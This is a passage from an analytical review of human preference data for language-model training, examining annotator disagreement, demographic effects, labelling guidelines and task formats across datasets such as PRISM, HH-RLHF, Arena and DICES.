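The 18 percent appears to come from the assumed normal distribution rather than a count of individuals. A normal distribution with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 has about 19 percent of its area above zero. This method can overstate how many annotators prefer paragraphs, because differences in carelessness also spread out the slopes. Suppose half the annotators had a slope of −0.74 and the other half clicked at random, with a slope of zero. The mean would be −0.37 and the standard deviation 0.37, and a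 normal distribution would put 16 percent of annotators above zero, even though nobody preferred paragraphs.

But carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation. It would widen the spread of every strong effect in proportion to the effect's strength, yet the effect for practical suggestions is slightly stronger than the one for lists and has only about half the spread. Even if carelessness accounted for all of the 0.22 spread for practical suggestions, removing the same amount of noise from the lists effect would leave a spread of about 0.36. If preferences are normally distributed, about 15 percent of annotators would still prefer paragraphs.

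The differences also help to predict new choices. Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to annotators with few labels, then adjusted only the slope for paragraphs for each more active annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations. Predictions for that annotator's other conversations improved by up to 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but it comes from one attribute and shows that at least some of the variation persists across conversations. Choosing conversations whose responses differed most in format produced larger gains from fewer examples.

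The result is consistent with the causes Zhang and colleagues inferred, which prominently include format and verbosity. It doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of why annotators disagreed about a pair. However, it covers only one dataset, and few others have enough labels per annotator to repeat the analysis.

### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

Developers have practical reasons to filter out disagreement or take a majority vote. A chatbot has to give one answer at a time, and a conventional reward model produces one score. Some minority labels are also wrong. In one HelpSteer2 pair that Zhang and colleagues examined, the user asked how to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that response probably missed the mistake, so a developer loses nothing by discarding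 that label.

Removing divisive items can even protect minority views. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Chatbots built to refuse such requests lost marks for a policy that many people support. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general tests of ability.

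Xu and colleagues argue that disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake, as a record of the range of people's values. They want developers to choose annotators who reflect the intended users, collect ratings as well as comparisons, and release every annotator's labels. Their case is partly moral and doesn't depend on better benchmark results. They acknowledge that real variation is still hard to separate from error in practice. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because a dataset that keeps every disagreement will also keep those caused by error.

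In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that choosing a single winning response hides others that people would accept. They recruited 20 Malaysians and had three of them review each of 107 prompts about local life, with three responses per prompt. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not and explained why. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. The year of Malaysia's independence illustrates their argument, since it could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

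The 79 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they rated. Random acceptance at that rate would have left about 80 percent of prompts with two or more majority-approved responses, close to the observed 79 percent. The response listed first was the single winner on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. Chua and colleagues contrast this with the nearly equal numbers of prompts on which each had majority support, but random acceptance would also produce about 56, 31 and 19 winners if ties went to the response listed first. The written explanations are therefore better evidence that participants had coherent reasons than the counts are.

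The study also measures whether people accept more than one answer, which is different from whether they disagree with each other. Three people who all accept both 1957 and 1963 agree completely, and would differ only if they had to pick one. The study therefore supports letting annotators mark ties or approve several responses, but it provides little evidence of how often people hold opposing preferences.

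Developers can have both a usable training label and a record of dissent. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A developer could likewise train on the majority's choice and release the individual labels, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

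## Annotator demographics: how much they explain

Some lasting differences between annotators correlate with traits that a developer can record, such as age, gender, politics or country. Some studies find that demographic groups clearly differ in the responses they favour, while others find that an annotator's demographics barely help to predict their labels. Both findings can be true of the same data, though they can look contradictory.

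### Group averages and individual predictions

Suppose half the annotators are under 40 and half are older. The younger ones choose a list over prose 55 percent of the time and the older ones 45 percent. With enough labels, an auditor can be certain of this 10-point gap. But predicting a list for every younger annotator and prose for every older one would be right only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Two annotators from the same age group would agree on 50.5 percent of pairs, and two from different age groups on 49.5 percent.

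Researchers often express predictive value as the share of variance explained, or R², which runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). For two groups of equal size whose combined labels split about evenly,

$$R^2 = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' win rates. A 10-point gap explains 1 percent of the variance, and a 30-point gap 9 percent. Even a deep political division leaves most of the variance unexplained. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 73 percent of Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups), while 65 percent of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. If these were two separate groups of equal size, knowing a person's group would explain about 15 percent of the variance in their answers.

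A trait that explains 1 percent of the variance can still reverse an audit's findings. In the example, a pool of only younger annotators would favour lists, a pool of only older ones would favour prose, and a reward model would learn its pool's preference. Response attributes also explain little of the variance. In Arena data, the more formatted response wins about 59.5 percent of the time, which is a large effect for an audit, but by the same formula formatting explains less than 4 percent of the variance in pairs that differ in it.

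### Which models different groups prefer

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants answered a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on topics they chose. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

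The models' ranking depended on where participants came from. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of this is probably chance, because the ranking also changed considerably when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people. Different groups also talked about different things. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel, so a model that handles elections badly could look unpopular with them even if everyone judged its replies the same way.

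The nearest thing to a recent replication is HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and UK. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in those age groups.

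The larger figure for age is unlikely to be due to chance, because each trait divided the same set of comparisons and age divided them into no more groups than the other traits did. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in a model's score could move it several places. An auditor therefore can't infer from a shift of 2.8 places how well age predicts an individual's choice, or which attributes older people like.

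### Attribute effects that differ by group

Community Alignment records each annotator's country, age, gender, education and politics. To find out whether attribute effects vary with these traits, Movva and colleagues fitted two regressions for each attribute, one with a single coefficient for everyone and one that let the coefficient differ between groups. They tested whether the second improved the fit to the labels by more than its extra parameters would by chance.

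They found 17 differences: five by country, five by politics, four by education, two by gender and one by age. The effect of using prose instead of a list varied with age, education and gender. The penalty for emphasising sustainability varied with politics and country, though politics probably doesn't explain the size of the penalty.

The results give p-values but not the sizes or directions of the differences, and in a large dataset even a trivial difference can have a tiny p-value. Movva and colleagues corrected for the number of attributes but apparently not for testing five traits. If they tested 31 attributes on each trait, correcting for all 155 tests would leave 11 of the 17 differences significant.

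The regressions also have no term for individual annotators, so they treat many labels from one person as if they came from different people. A few prolific annotators who dislike lists could make their whole age group look different. This is a particular risk for the choice between prose and lists, where individuals differ most.

A dataset can also miss group differences because its responses are too similar. The study behind Community Alignment found that the preferences reflected in 21 language models' responses varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries (cited in Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*).

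Some choices may not divide people by demographic group. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, producing about 23,000 labels. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given psychological trait at similar rates, though the researchers recommend a larger and more varied sample.

### Safety ratings from a balanced group

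In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Everyone rated every conversation, so the groups could not choose different topics. Each conversation therefore had 123 ratings, while most annotation projects collect only three to five per item.

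The groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. This is probably because the second measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it rises when a group gives the same answer to most conversations.

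These results leave out 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for poor-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They dropped 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Filtering for quality can therefore unintentionally change a pool's demographics.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether group differences carry over to a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

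These percentages come from an ordinal regression, where such figures normally describe odds. On that reading, if half of women's toxicity ratings fell above some point on the scale, about 45 percent of men's would. The 44 percent difference in emotional awareness would mean that 59 percent of one group's ratings fell above a point that 50 percent of the other's did. People of the same gender also disagreed with each other a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among women and the same among men.

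The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from each group and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' output. They also varied the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. The table compares the effects on toxicity, and negative numbers mean less toxic output.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
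| Five-point scale instead of two-point | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | −0.084 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | −0.203 |

How the developer processed the ratings therefore mattered more than whether men or women supplied them. The amount of training data could explain part of this, because keeping every rating gives about three training examples per response and a majority vote gives one. But averaging the ratings also gives one example per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. Averaging still counts a single severe rating, which a majority vote discards.

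A model can also become less toxic without representing the raters better. If most people consider a response harmless, a model that learns to avoid it will score well on this test but disagree with the majority. The experiment shows that choices about annotators and processing affect a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which choice reflects people's views most accurately.

The DICES and Ali results come from ratings of single texts and may not carry over to preference pairs. If one group scores every response higher than another group does, their ratings will differ, but they can still make the same choices between two responses. A group difference affects preference labels only if the groups value some attribute differently.

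### How much variance demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to predict subjective ratings, including toxicity, politeness and irony, from what ten datasets recorded about their annotators. The regression allowed each text its own average rating. Information about annotators explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance. The 10.6 percent came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so demographics alone would explain less. In a US election survey, the same kind of information explained 72 percent of the variance in how people voted for president.

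The figures for ratings are low partly because the total variance includes differences between texts, which no fact about an annotator could explain. Leaving those out raises the range to about 1 to 15 percent. Random error also limits how much any trait could explain. In the earlier example, where lasting differences accounted for 12 of the 37 points of disagreement, even perfect knowledge of everyone's lasting preferences would explain only about a third of the variance within a pair. A trait that explained 5 percent of that variance would account for roughly 15 percent of the lasting differences.

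The regression also assumes that a trait raises or lowers a person's ratings of every text equally. If gay annotators rated homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators did, and the remaining comments as less toxic, they could appear no different on average. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, avoided this problem by training a language model that processed the text and the annotator's details together. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, and compared four kinds of input: the text alone, and the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with the annotator's ID number, or with both.

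When the model predicted how annotators it had already seen would rate new texts, demographics helped somewhat and the annotator's identifying number helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. Demographics barely helped when the model predicted ratings from new annotators.

To explain these results, the researchers compared annotators who had unique combinations of traits with those who had common ones. Demographics greatly improved predictions for annotators with unique combinations but did not consistently improve them for the others. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals by their combinations of traits, without learning much about how traits relate to judgements.

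An earlier experiment by Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, supports the same conclusion. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They started with a toxicity model that had a separate component for each of 5,002 annotators, then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. These shared components did not significantly improve the model, and assigning annotators to groups at random worked about equally well.

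These experiments are good evidence that demographics add little once a model has a person's own labels, but weaker evidence that groups hardly differ. DICES, one of the five datasets in the 2025 study, has only 104 usable raters, and a model can't learn much about a combination of traits that only two or three of them share. The findings also conflict with those of Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), who predicted individual ratings better from demographics than from identifiers. All the annotators in the five datasets were in the US, so the 2025 study could not test for differences between countries.

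### How many labels a group comparison needs

Detecting a difference between two equal halves of a sample takes four times as many labels as detecting an overall effect of the same size. When the win rate is near 50%, its variance over n pairs is about 0.25/n. Each half has only n/2 pairs, so its win rate has a variance of about 0.5/n. The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of their variances, about 1/n, which is four times the variance of the overall win rate.

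Random error again multiplies the requirement by the same factor as for an overall effect, about 3.8 at 63 percent agreement. The table uses the same detection standard as before.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Pairs needed without error | Pairs needed at 63% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate 3 points above an even split | 2,200 | 8,400 |
| 3-point gap between two equal groups | 8,700 | 33,500 |
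| 3-point gap between a tenth of annotators and the rest | 24,200 | 93,100 |
| 1.5-point gap between two equal groups | 34,800 | 134,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since groups often share a preference and differ only in its strength. Detecting a gap half the size of the overall effect takes 16 times as many pairs as detecting the effect itself. Finding no group differences in a few thousand pairs is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

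Detecting differences between groups depends on the number of annotators as well as the number of labels. Suppose individuals' true win rates for an attribute vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a 3-point gap between two groups of equal size then takes about 350 annotators in total, even if each of them labels an unlimited number of pairs. About 40 people labeled comparisons for InstructGPT. With that many annotators, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. DICES has 36,400 ratings after filtering, but only 25 White and 23 Black raters.

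### Groups with different error rates

Groups with identical preferences will look different if one makes more random errors. Suppose two groups would both choose the politer response in 60 percent of pairs, but the first group's flip rate is 0.10 and the second's is 0.25. The politer response will win in 58 percent of the first group's labels and 55 percent of the second's. An auditor comparing these percentages would wrongly report that the first group cares more about politeness.

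Consistency varied with age, gender and ethnicity in the conjoint surveys by Clayton and colleagues, so differences in agreement between groups could reflect error as well as preference. To separate the two, an auditor needs repeated pairs from every group as well as each group's agreement rate.

### From the hired pool to a wider population

An audit describes the preferences of the people who supplied the labels. To estimate what a wider population would prefer, an auditor can give more weight to labels from under-represented groups. Suppose younger annotators supply 80 percent of the labels and choose lists 55 percent of the time, while older annotators supply the other 20 percent and choose lists 45 percent of the time. Overall, annotators choose lists 53 percent of the time. If the population has equal numbers of younger and older people, the auditor can weight each younger annotator's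 label by 0.625 and each older annotator's by 2.5, which gives the correct figure of 50 percent.

Reweighting reduces precision. In this example, the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from a balanced sample 64 percent of the size, because a few older annotators have a large influence on the result. Petrova and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting similar numbers from each of 22 groups before weighting their results to match the census.

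Reweighting by age also assumes that older annotators resemble other older people, and it can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. All of PRISM's participants were English speakers recruited through the website Prolific, and 84 percent had already used a language model directly or through another product. If frequent chatbot users like lists more than other people of the same age do, reweighting by age will leave that bias in place.

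Professional background is another trait that demographic questionnaires often omit. In DICES, a trust-and-safety expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34 percent of conversations. In most of these, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. Reweighting the crowd by age, gender and ethnicity probably would not close a gap that large.

A representative average can also leave many people dissatisfied. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of PRISM participants choose one model for everybody. The models chosen by samples of 100 White people suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by representative samples of 100, but suited non-White people less well. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite among the up to four models that replied.

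Auditors can't make any of these adjustments for most datasets because, as Hu and Collier note, most language datasets include no information about their annotators. Arena's voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so the strong dislike of refusals in its data reflects people who visit a website to test chatbots and may not hold for the wider public. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a standard field where developers can record annotators' demographics. A summary of the annotator pool helps an auditor say whose preferences the data describe, but estimating group effects requires the traits of the person behind each label.

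### Identifiers or group labels

If developers can publish only one kind of information about annotators, an anonymous identifier for each person is usually more useful than demographic data. With identifiers, an auditor can estimate individual preferences, as Movva and colleagues did for lists, and notice when a few people supplied most of the labels. The auditor can also find groups that no questionnaire asked about, such as people who always choose the shorter response. The two studies by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that leaving out demographics sacrifices little predictive value.

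Identifiers can't replace demographics for comparing the annotator pool with the wider population. An auditor who knows only that annotator 72 prefers prose can't tell whether the pool contains too many people like annotator 72. Reweighting needs traits that also appear in a census or another survey of the population.

Publishing both makes annotators easier to identify. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, a combination of age, gender, race and education often singled out one annotator in the data. PRISM gives participants pseudonymous identifiers and forbids dataset users from trying to identify them. Developers can reduce the risk further by publishing broad categories, such as three age bands instead of exact ages, that still let readers compare the pool with a census.

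## Instructions and task design: how guidelines shape the labels

Two annotators with the same tastes can label the same pair of responses differently if their guidelines (the written instructions for judging responses) differ. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, and one response explains while the other declines. An annotator told to put helpfulness first will choose the explanation, while one told to put harmlessness first will probably choose the refusal, even if both would have wanted the explanation for themselves. If an audit finds a preference for refusals, that preference may only reflect the guidelines.

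### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling task. In a descriptive task, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. In a prescriptive task, they apply a view someone else has written down, as a social media company's moderators apply its content policy.

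High agreement in a descriptive task suggests that annotators hold similar views. In a prescriptive task, it shows that they read the rule the same way, but not that they agree with it or that it is a good rule. Low agreement in a descriptive task may reflect real differences in people's views, though it may also come from error. In a prescriptive task, low agreement is always a problem, because either some annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear.

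Preference labelling usually combines set rules with annotators' own judgement. The guidelines name some criteria, such as accuracy and politeness, but let annotators decide how to weigh them. Röttger and colleagues warn that such mixed datasets neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently. Auditors also have difficulty interpreting the labels, because some follow a rule, others follow the annotator's taste, and the dataset doesn't record which.

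### The instructions behind three datasets

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. An audit of the two sets of labels could find that the same 40 or so people treated refusals in opposite ways.

The well-known published excerpt comes from the evaluation guidelines, so it is a poor guide to what the reward model learned. Under these guidelines, labelers can prefer a more helpful response that is less truthful or harmless only if it is much more helpful, only slightly worse in those other respects, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, the guidelines ask labelers to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the hardest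 decisions depend on personal taste. The guidelines also warn against long or rambling answers, so if the resulting labels favor brevity, labelers may have preferred shorter answers or simply followed the instructions.

All 19 labelers who answered a survey said the instructions made their task clear. Labelers on the project still disagreed on about 27 percent of comparisons, so instructions can be clear without settling which response is better.

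The researchers also influenced the labels through hiring. They asked candidates to rank several responses to the same prompts and looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own rankings, so a candidate with unusual but consistent tastes was less likely to be hired.

Anthropic gave much lighter guidance for HH-RLHF, largely leaving workers to decide what was helpful or harmful. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two tasks. In one, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, so their choice has to be reversed before a reward model can learn harmlessness from it. Comparisons from the second task make up about a quarter of the data. They record what workers thought was harmful, which may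 differ from what they would have liked to read.

Even the helpfulness task came with a page of advanced instructions, under which the assistant should ask for more information only when relevant, never condone illegal behaviour, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Some of the attribute effects that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF match these instructions. For example, responses that give direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions have a win rate 7 points higher.

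Other effects fit the instructions less well. The same page praised answers that were "appropriately humble" about what the assistant could not know, yet responses that express uncertainty or deflect have a win rate 14 points lower. It also told workers to be very suspicious of web links, which the model often invented, but they still often preferred responses with links that did not work. Guidelines therefore can't be read as a summary of the labels, because workers followed some rules, ignored others, and probably never checked many of the links.

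PRISM's instructions mostly concerned what to talk about. Participants held some conversations on topics of their choice and others about values or controversial subjects. They then rated the replies on a slider that hid its numerical values to keep them from fixing on round numbers. Instructions about topics affect which prompts enter a dataset, but give raters little direction on which reply to prefer.

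### How seldom developers release guidelines

For most preference data, an auditor can't make even these comparisons. Lambert describes the instructions that developers and data vendors agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published instructions is still the InstructGPT document from 2022. The instructions for today's leading chatbots are probably longer and stricter, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

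Publishing one document would also not be enough if the rules changed during the work. Ouyang and colleagues revised their guidelines as they changed what they measured and found instructions that confused people. They also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack. An auditor needs dated versions of the guidelines and the date of each label to know which rules applied to it.

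### Scores, choices and speech

The form of the task can change labels even when the criteria stay the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course relabel 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. Two annotators judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw both responses and chose one or neither.

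Annotators agreed at similar rates in the two formats, giving the same verdict on 59 percent of items when choosing and on 54 percent when the researchers derived the verdict from their scores. This is evidence against the common belief that people choose more consistently than they score.

Annotators' score-based verdicts matched their own choices only 60 percent of the time. Changing the format altered the verdict about as often as changing the annotator did. Most of the mismatches were mild. In 28 percent of all cases, the annotator named a winner in one format and a tie in the other, and in 12 percent the winner changed. By comparison, two different annotators making choices named opposite winners 19 percent of the time.

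The items that divided annotators also differed between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the two sets of highly ambiguous items at 0.25, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with two annotators per item, whether they disagree is partly luck, and repeating the same format would also have produced a somewhat different set. The 60 percent match has the same problem, since some of the mismatches may reflect inconsistency that annotators would also have shown if they had repeated the task in the same format. A third round repeating one of the formats would have separated the effect of format from this ordinary variation.

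*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an even larger conflict, with ratings and rankings of the same responses implying different preferences in about 60 percent of cases. Ties probably explain much of this too, because people judged the responses equal in 41 percent of the ratings and 31 percent of the rankings. When one response was rated higher, it was also ranked higher more than half the time. A developer who converts ratings into preference pairs and discards the ties will therefore keep different pairs from one who asks annotators to choose directly.

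Hearing a response instead of reading it may matter more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) converted 100 pairs of responses from PRISM to speech and randomly assigned 106 people to read or listen. After exclusions, each response had about nine ratings in each format. Readers and listeners gave the same response the higher average rating on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance.

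Some mismatch would occur even if the medium made no difference, because nine people are a small sample. The study did not compare two separate groups of readers, but a rough estimate from its reliability figures is that two such groups with identical preferences should pick the same winner on about three quarters of prompts. This assumes the ratings capture the gap between two responses as well as they capture single responses. The gap is probably harder to measure, so the true figure may be lower. A statistical model of the individual ratings provides better evidence, because it fitted significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt. Speech changed people's preferences on particular prompts but did not consistently favour one kind of response.

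Length affected listeners' ratings less than readers'. An increase of one standard deviation raised ratings by 3.5 points out of 100 for listeners and 4.9 for readers, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. If the difference holds up, an audit of written data will overstate how much users of a voice assistant like long answers.

### Confident answers and judgements of accuracy

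Annotators told to reward accuracy can do so only if they notice factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked the same responses for ten defined types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Refusals lowered the overall scores most and factual errors much less, so labels based on annotators' own criteria may hide factual errors.

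A stricter task did not fully solve this. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or with authority. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response sounded confident. They judged that cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

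These crowdworkers had a definition of the error and only needed to apply it, but another check confirms that they found this hard. Some responses were answers to a different prompt. Although the instructions told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of what the user had asked, they still marked these responses as less accurate, apparently because an answer that was bad in one way seemed bad in others.

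An audit of such labels could find a preference for confidence even if the guidelines ask only for accuracy and nobody wanted confident answers. Since most annotators err in the same direction, the error can also raise agreement, and collecting more labels or correcting for random error will not remove it. A sample of pairs checked by people with time to look up the facts would reveal the error.

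### Experiments that change only the guidelines

The studies above change the format, the medium or the responses. To measure the effect of guidelines, researchers need to give similar annotators different guidelines and keep everything else fixed. Few such experiments exist, and the clearest one concerns hate speech rather than preference pairs.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

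| Question | Further guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because both groups answered the same question. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by 21 points. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal feelings, and the posts that divided annotators did not differ systematically between those two groups. People told to apply criteria apparently fall back on their own views when the criteria are brief. If the same is true of preference labelling, annotators given a one-line instruction to choose the "more helpful" response will rely on their own idea of helpfulness.

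The kappas also imply that the less common answer made up about 20, 20 and 17 percent of labels in the three rows, which roughly indicates how many posts each group called hateful. If the less common answer was the same each time, the detailed guidelines barely changed the total number of posts marked hateful but had a large effect on whether annotators marked the same ones. An auditor comparing only the totals would have concluded that the guidelines made little difference.

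Guidelines may affect preference labels less than hate speech labels. A hate speech policy can list protected groups and forbidden acts, but no list covers every way in which one poem or piece of advice can be better than another. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which varies only the wording of the question. Two versions each favour a particular theory of how people form preferences, and a neutral version serves as a control. The study then measures how closely each group's choices fit the theories.

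Researchers can run similar tests on AI annotators cheaply. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) gave language models either a minimal task description or the full guidelines written for human annotators. The full guidelines substantially improved performance for every model and dataset. However, these tasks had reference answers. When there is no reference answer for which response is better, longer guidelines might only make an AI annotator better at reproducing the guideline author's opinions.

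### Why refusals lose in Arena and win in HH-RLHF

The 31-point penalty for refusing in Arena data means that the refusing response wins about 34.5 percent of the time. In HH-RLHF, the 14-point penalty for going along with violent or illegal requests means that the refusing response wins about 57 percent of the time. The datasets differ in at least four ways that could each produce this conflict, so the conflict alone doesn't show that Anthropic's workers cared more about safety than Arena's visitors do.

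| Explanation | How it could produce the conflict | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Arena's visitors want what they asked for, while Anthropic's workers were doing a paid job | Both kinds of people label the same pairs under the same instructions |
| Instructions | Anthropic told workers to identify harm or reward polite refusals, while Arena asks for the better response | Similar people label the same pairs under randomly assigned instructions |
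| Prompts | Arena's refused requests include much sexual fiction, while HH-RLHF has more requests about violence and crime | Refusal effects calculated separately for each type of request |
| Response pool | A refusal may face a skilful answer in Arena and a clumsy one from a 2022 model in HH-RLHF | The same refusal paired with a good and a poor answer to the same prompt |

The attributes do not match exactly either. The HH-RLHF attribute concerns violent and illegal requests, while the Arena attribute covers refusals more broadly. Movva and colleagues found the Arena attribute in 16 percent of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 percent, so some of the 31 points may come from evasive or partial answers. But the pairs where the attribute was strongest mostly contained proper refusals of toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response in those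 pairs. The difference in definition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

Instructions probably explain much of the HH-RLHF result. In the red-teaming task, a worker who enjoyed a gruesome answer and thought it better written would still have marked it as more harmful. When the label is reversed, that choice counts in favour of the refusal. Arena does not require visitors to set aside their own preferences.

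An auditor could test part of this with existing data by calculating the effect separately for the two HH-RLHF tasks. If responses that go along with harmful requests lose only in the red-teaming task, the instruction to look for harm is a likely cause. If they also lose in the helpfulness task, workers either disliked such responses or were following the milder advice about polite refusals. The comparison would be imperfect because the prompts differ, though Anthropic suggested that workers on the helpfulness task sometimes ask for help with "sensitive/bad-seeming tasks".

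A new experiment would settle more, even a fairly small one. Researchers could collect pairs in which one response refuses, and randomly tell half the annotators to choose the response they would personally want and half to choose the less harmful one. If the instructions account for the full gap between 34.5 and 57 percent, about 155 labels would give an 80 percent chance of detecting their effect. If they account for only a fifth of the gap, the same chance would require about 3,900 labels. The labels should come from at least a few dozen people, so that one person's strong views can't decide the result.

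### The same instruction with different responses

PRISM and Community Alignment show that an instruction may determine little about the resulting data. Both told annotators to start conversations about values, but the attributes that distinguish paired responses differ between the two datasets, mainly because the researchers generated the responses differently.

Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps, which helps to explain this:

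$$P(\text{pair and label}) = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{responses} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, responses})$$

The instruction to talk about values affects the first step. The choice of models and what researchers tell them to write affect the second step. Guidelines about how to judge affect the third step.

In PRISM, the win rate is 14 points lower for responses that decline to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic, and 8 points lower for responses that assert a definite opinion. Participants seem to have wanted the model to discuss the question without taking a side. In Community Alignment, the win rate is 17 points higher for responses that emphasise practical steps over abstract advice about mindset. Each group could express only the preferences that its response pairs allowed, so these results don't show that PRISM's participants cared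 about neutrality and Community Alignment's about practicality.

The two datasets also differ in their annotators and in how they recorded their judgements, so a difference in *expressed* preferences could have many causes. The difference in available attributes has fewer possible causes because it doesn't depend on the labels. Researchers could isolate the effect of the responses by generating new answers to PRISM's prompts with Community Alignment's method and listing the attributes again.

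### Labelling with a shared codebook

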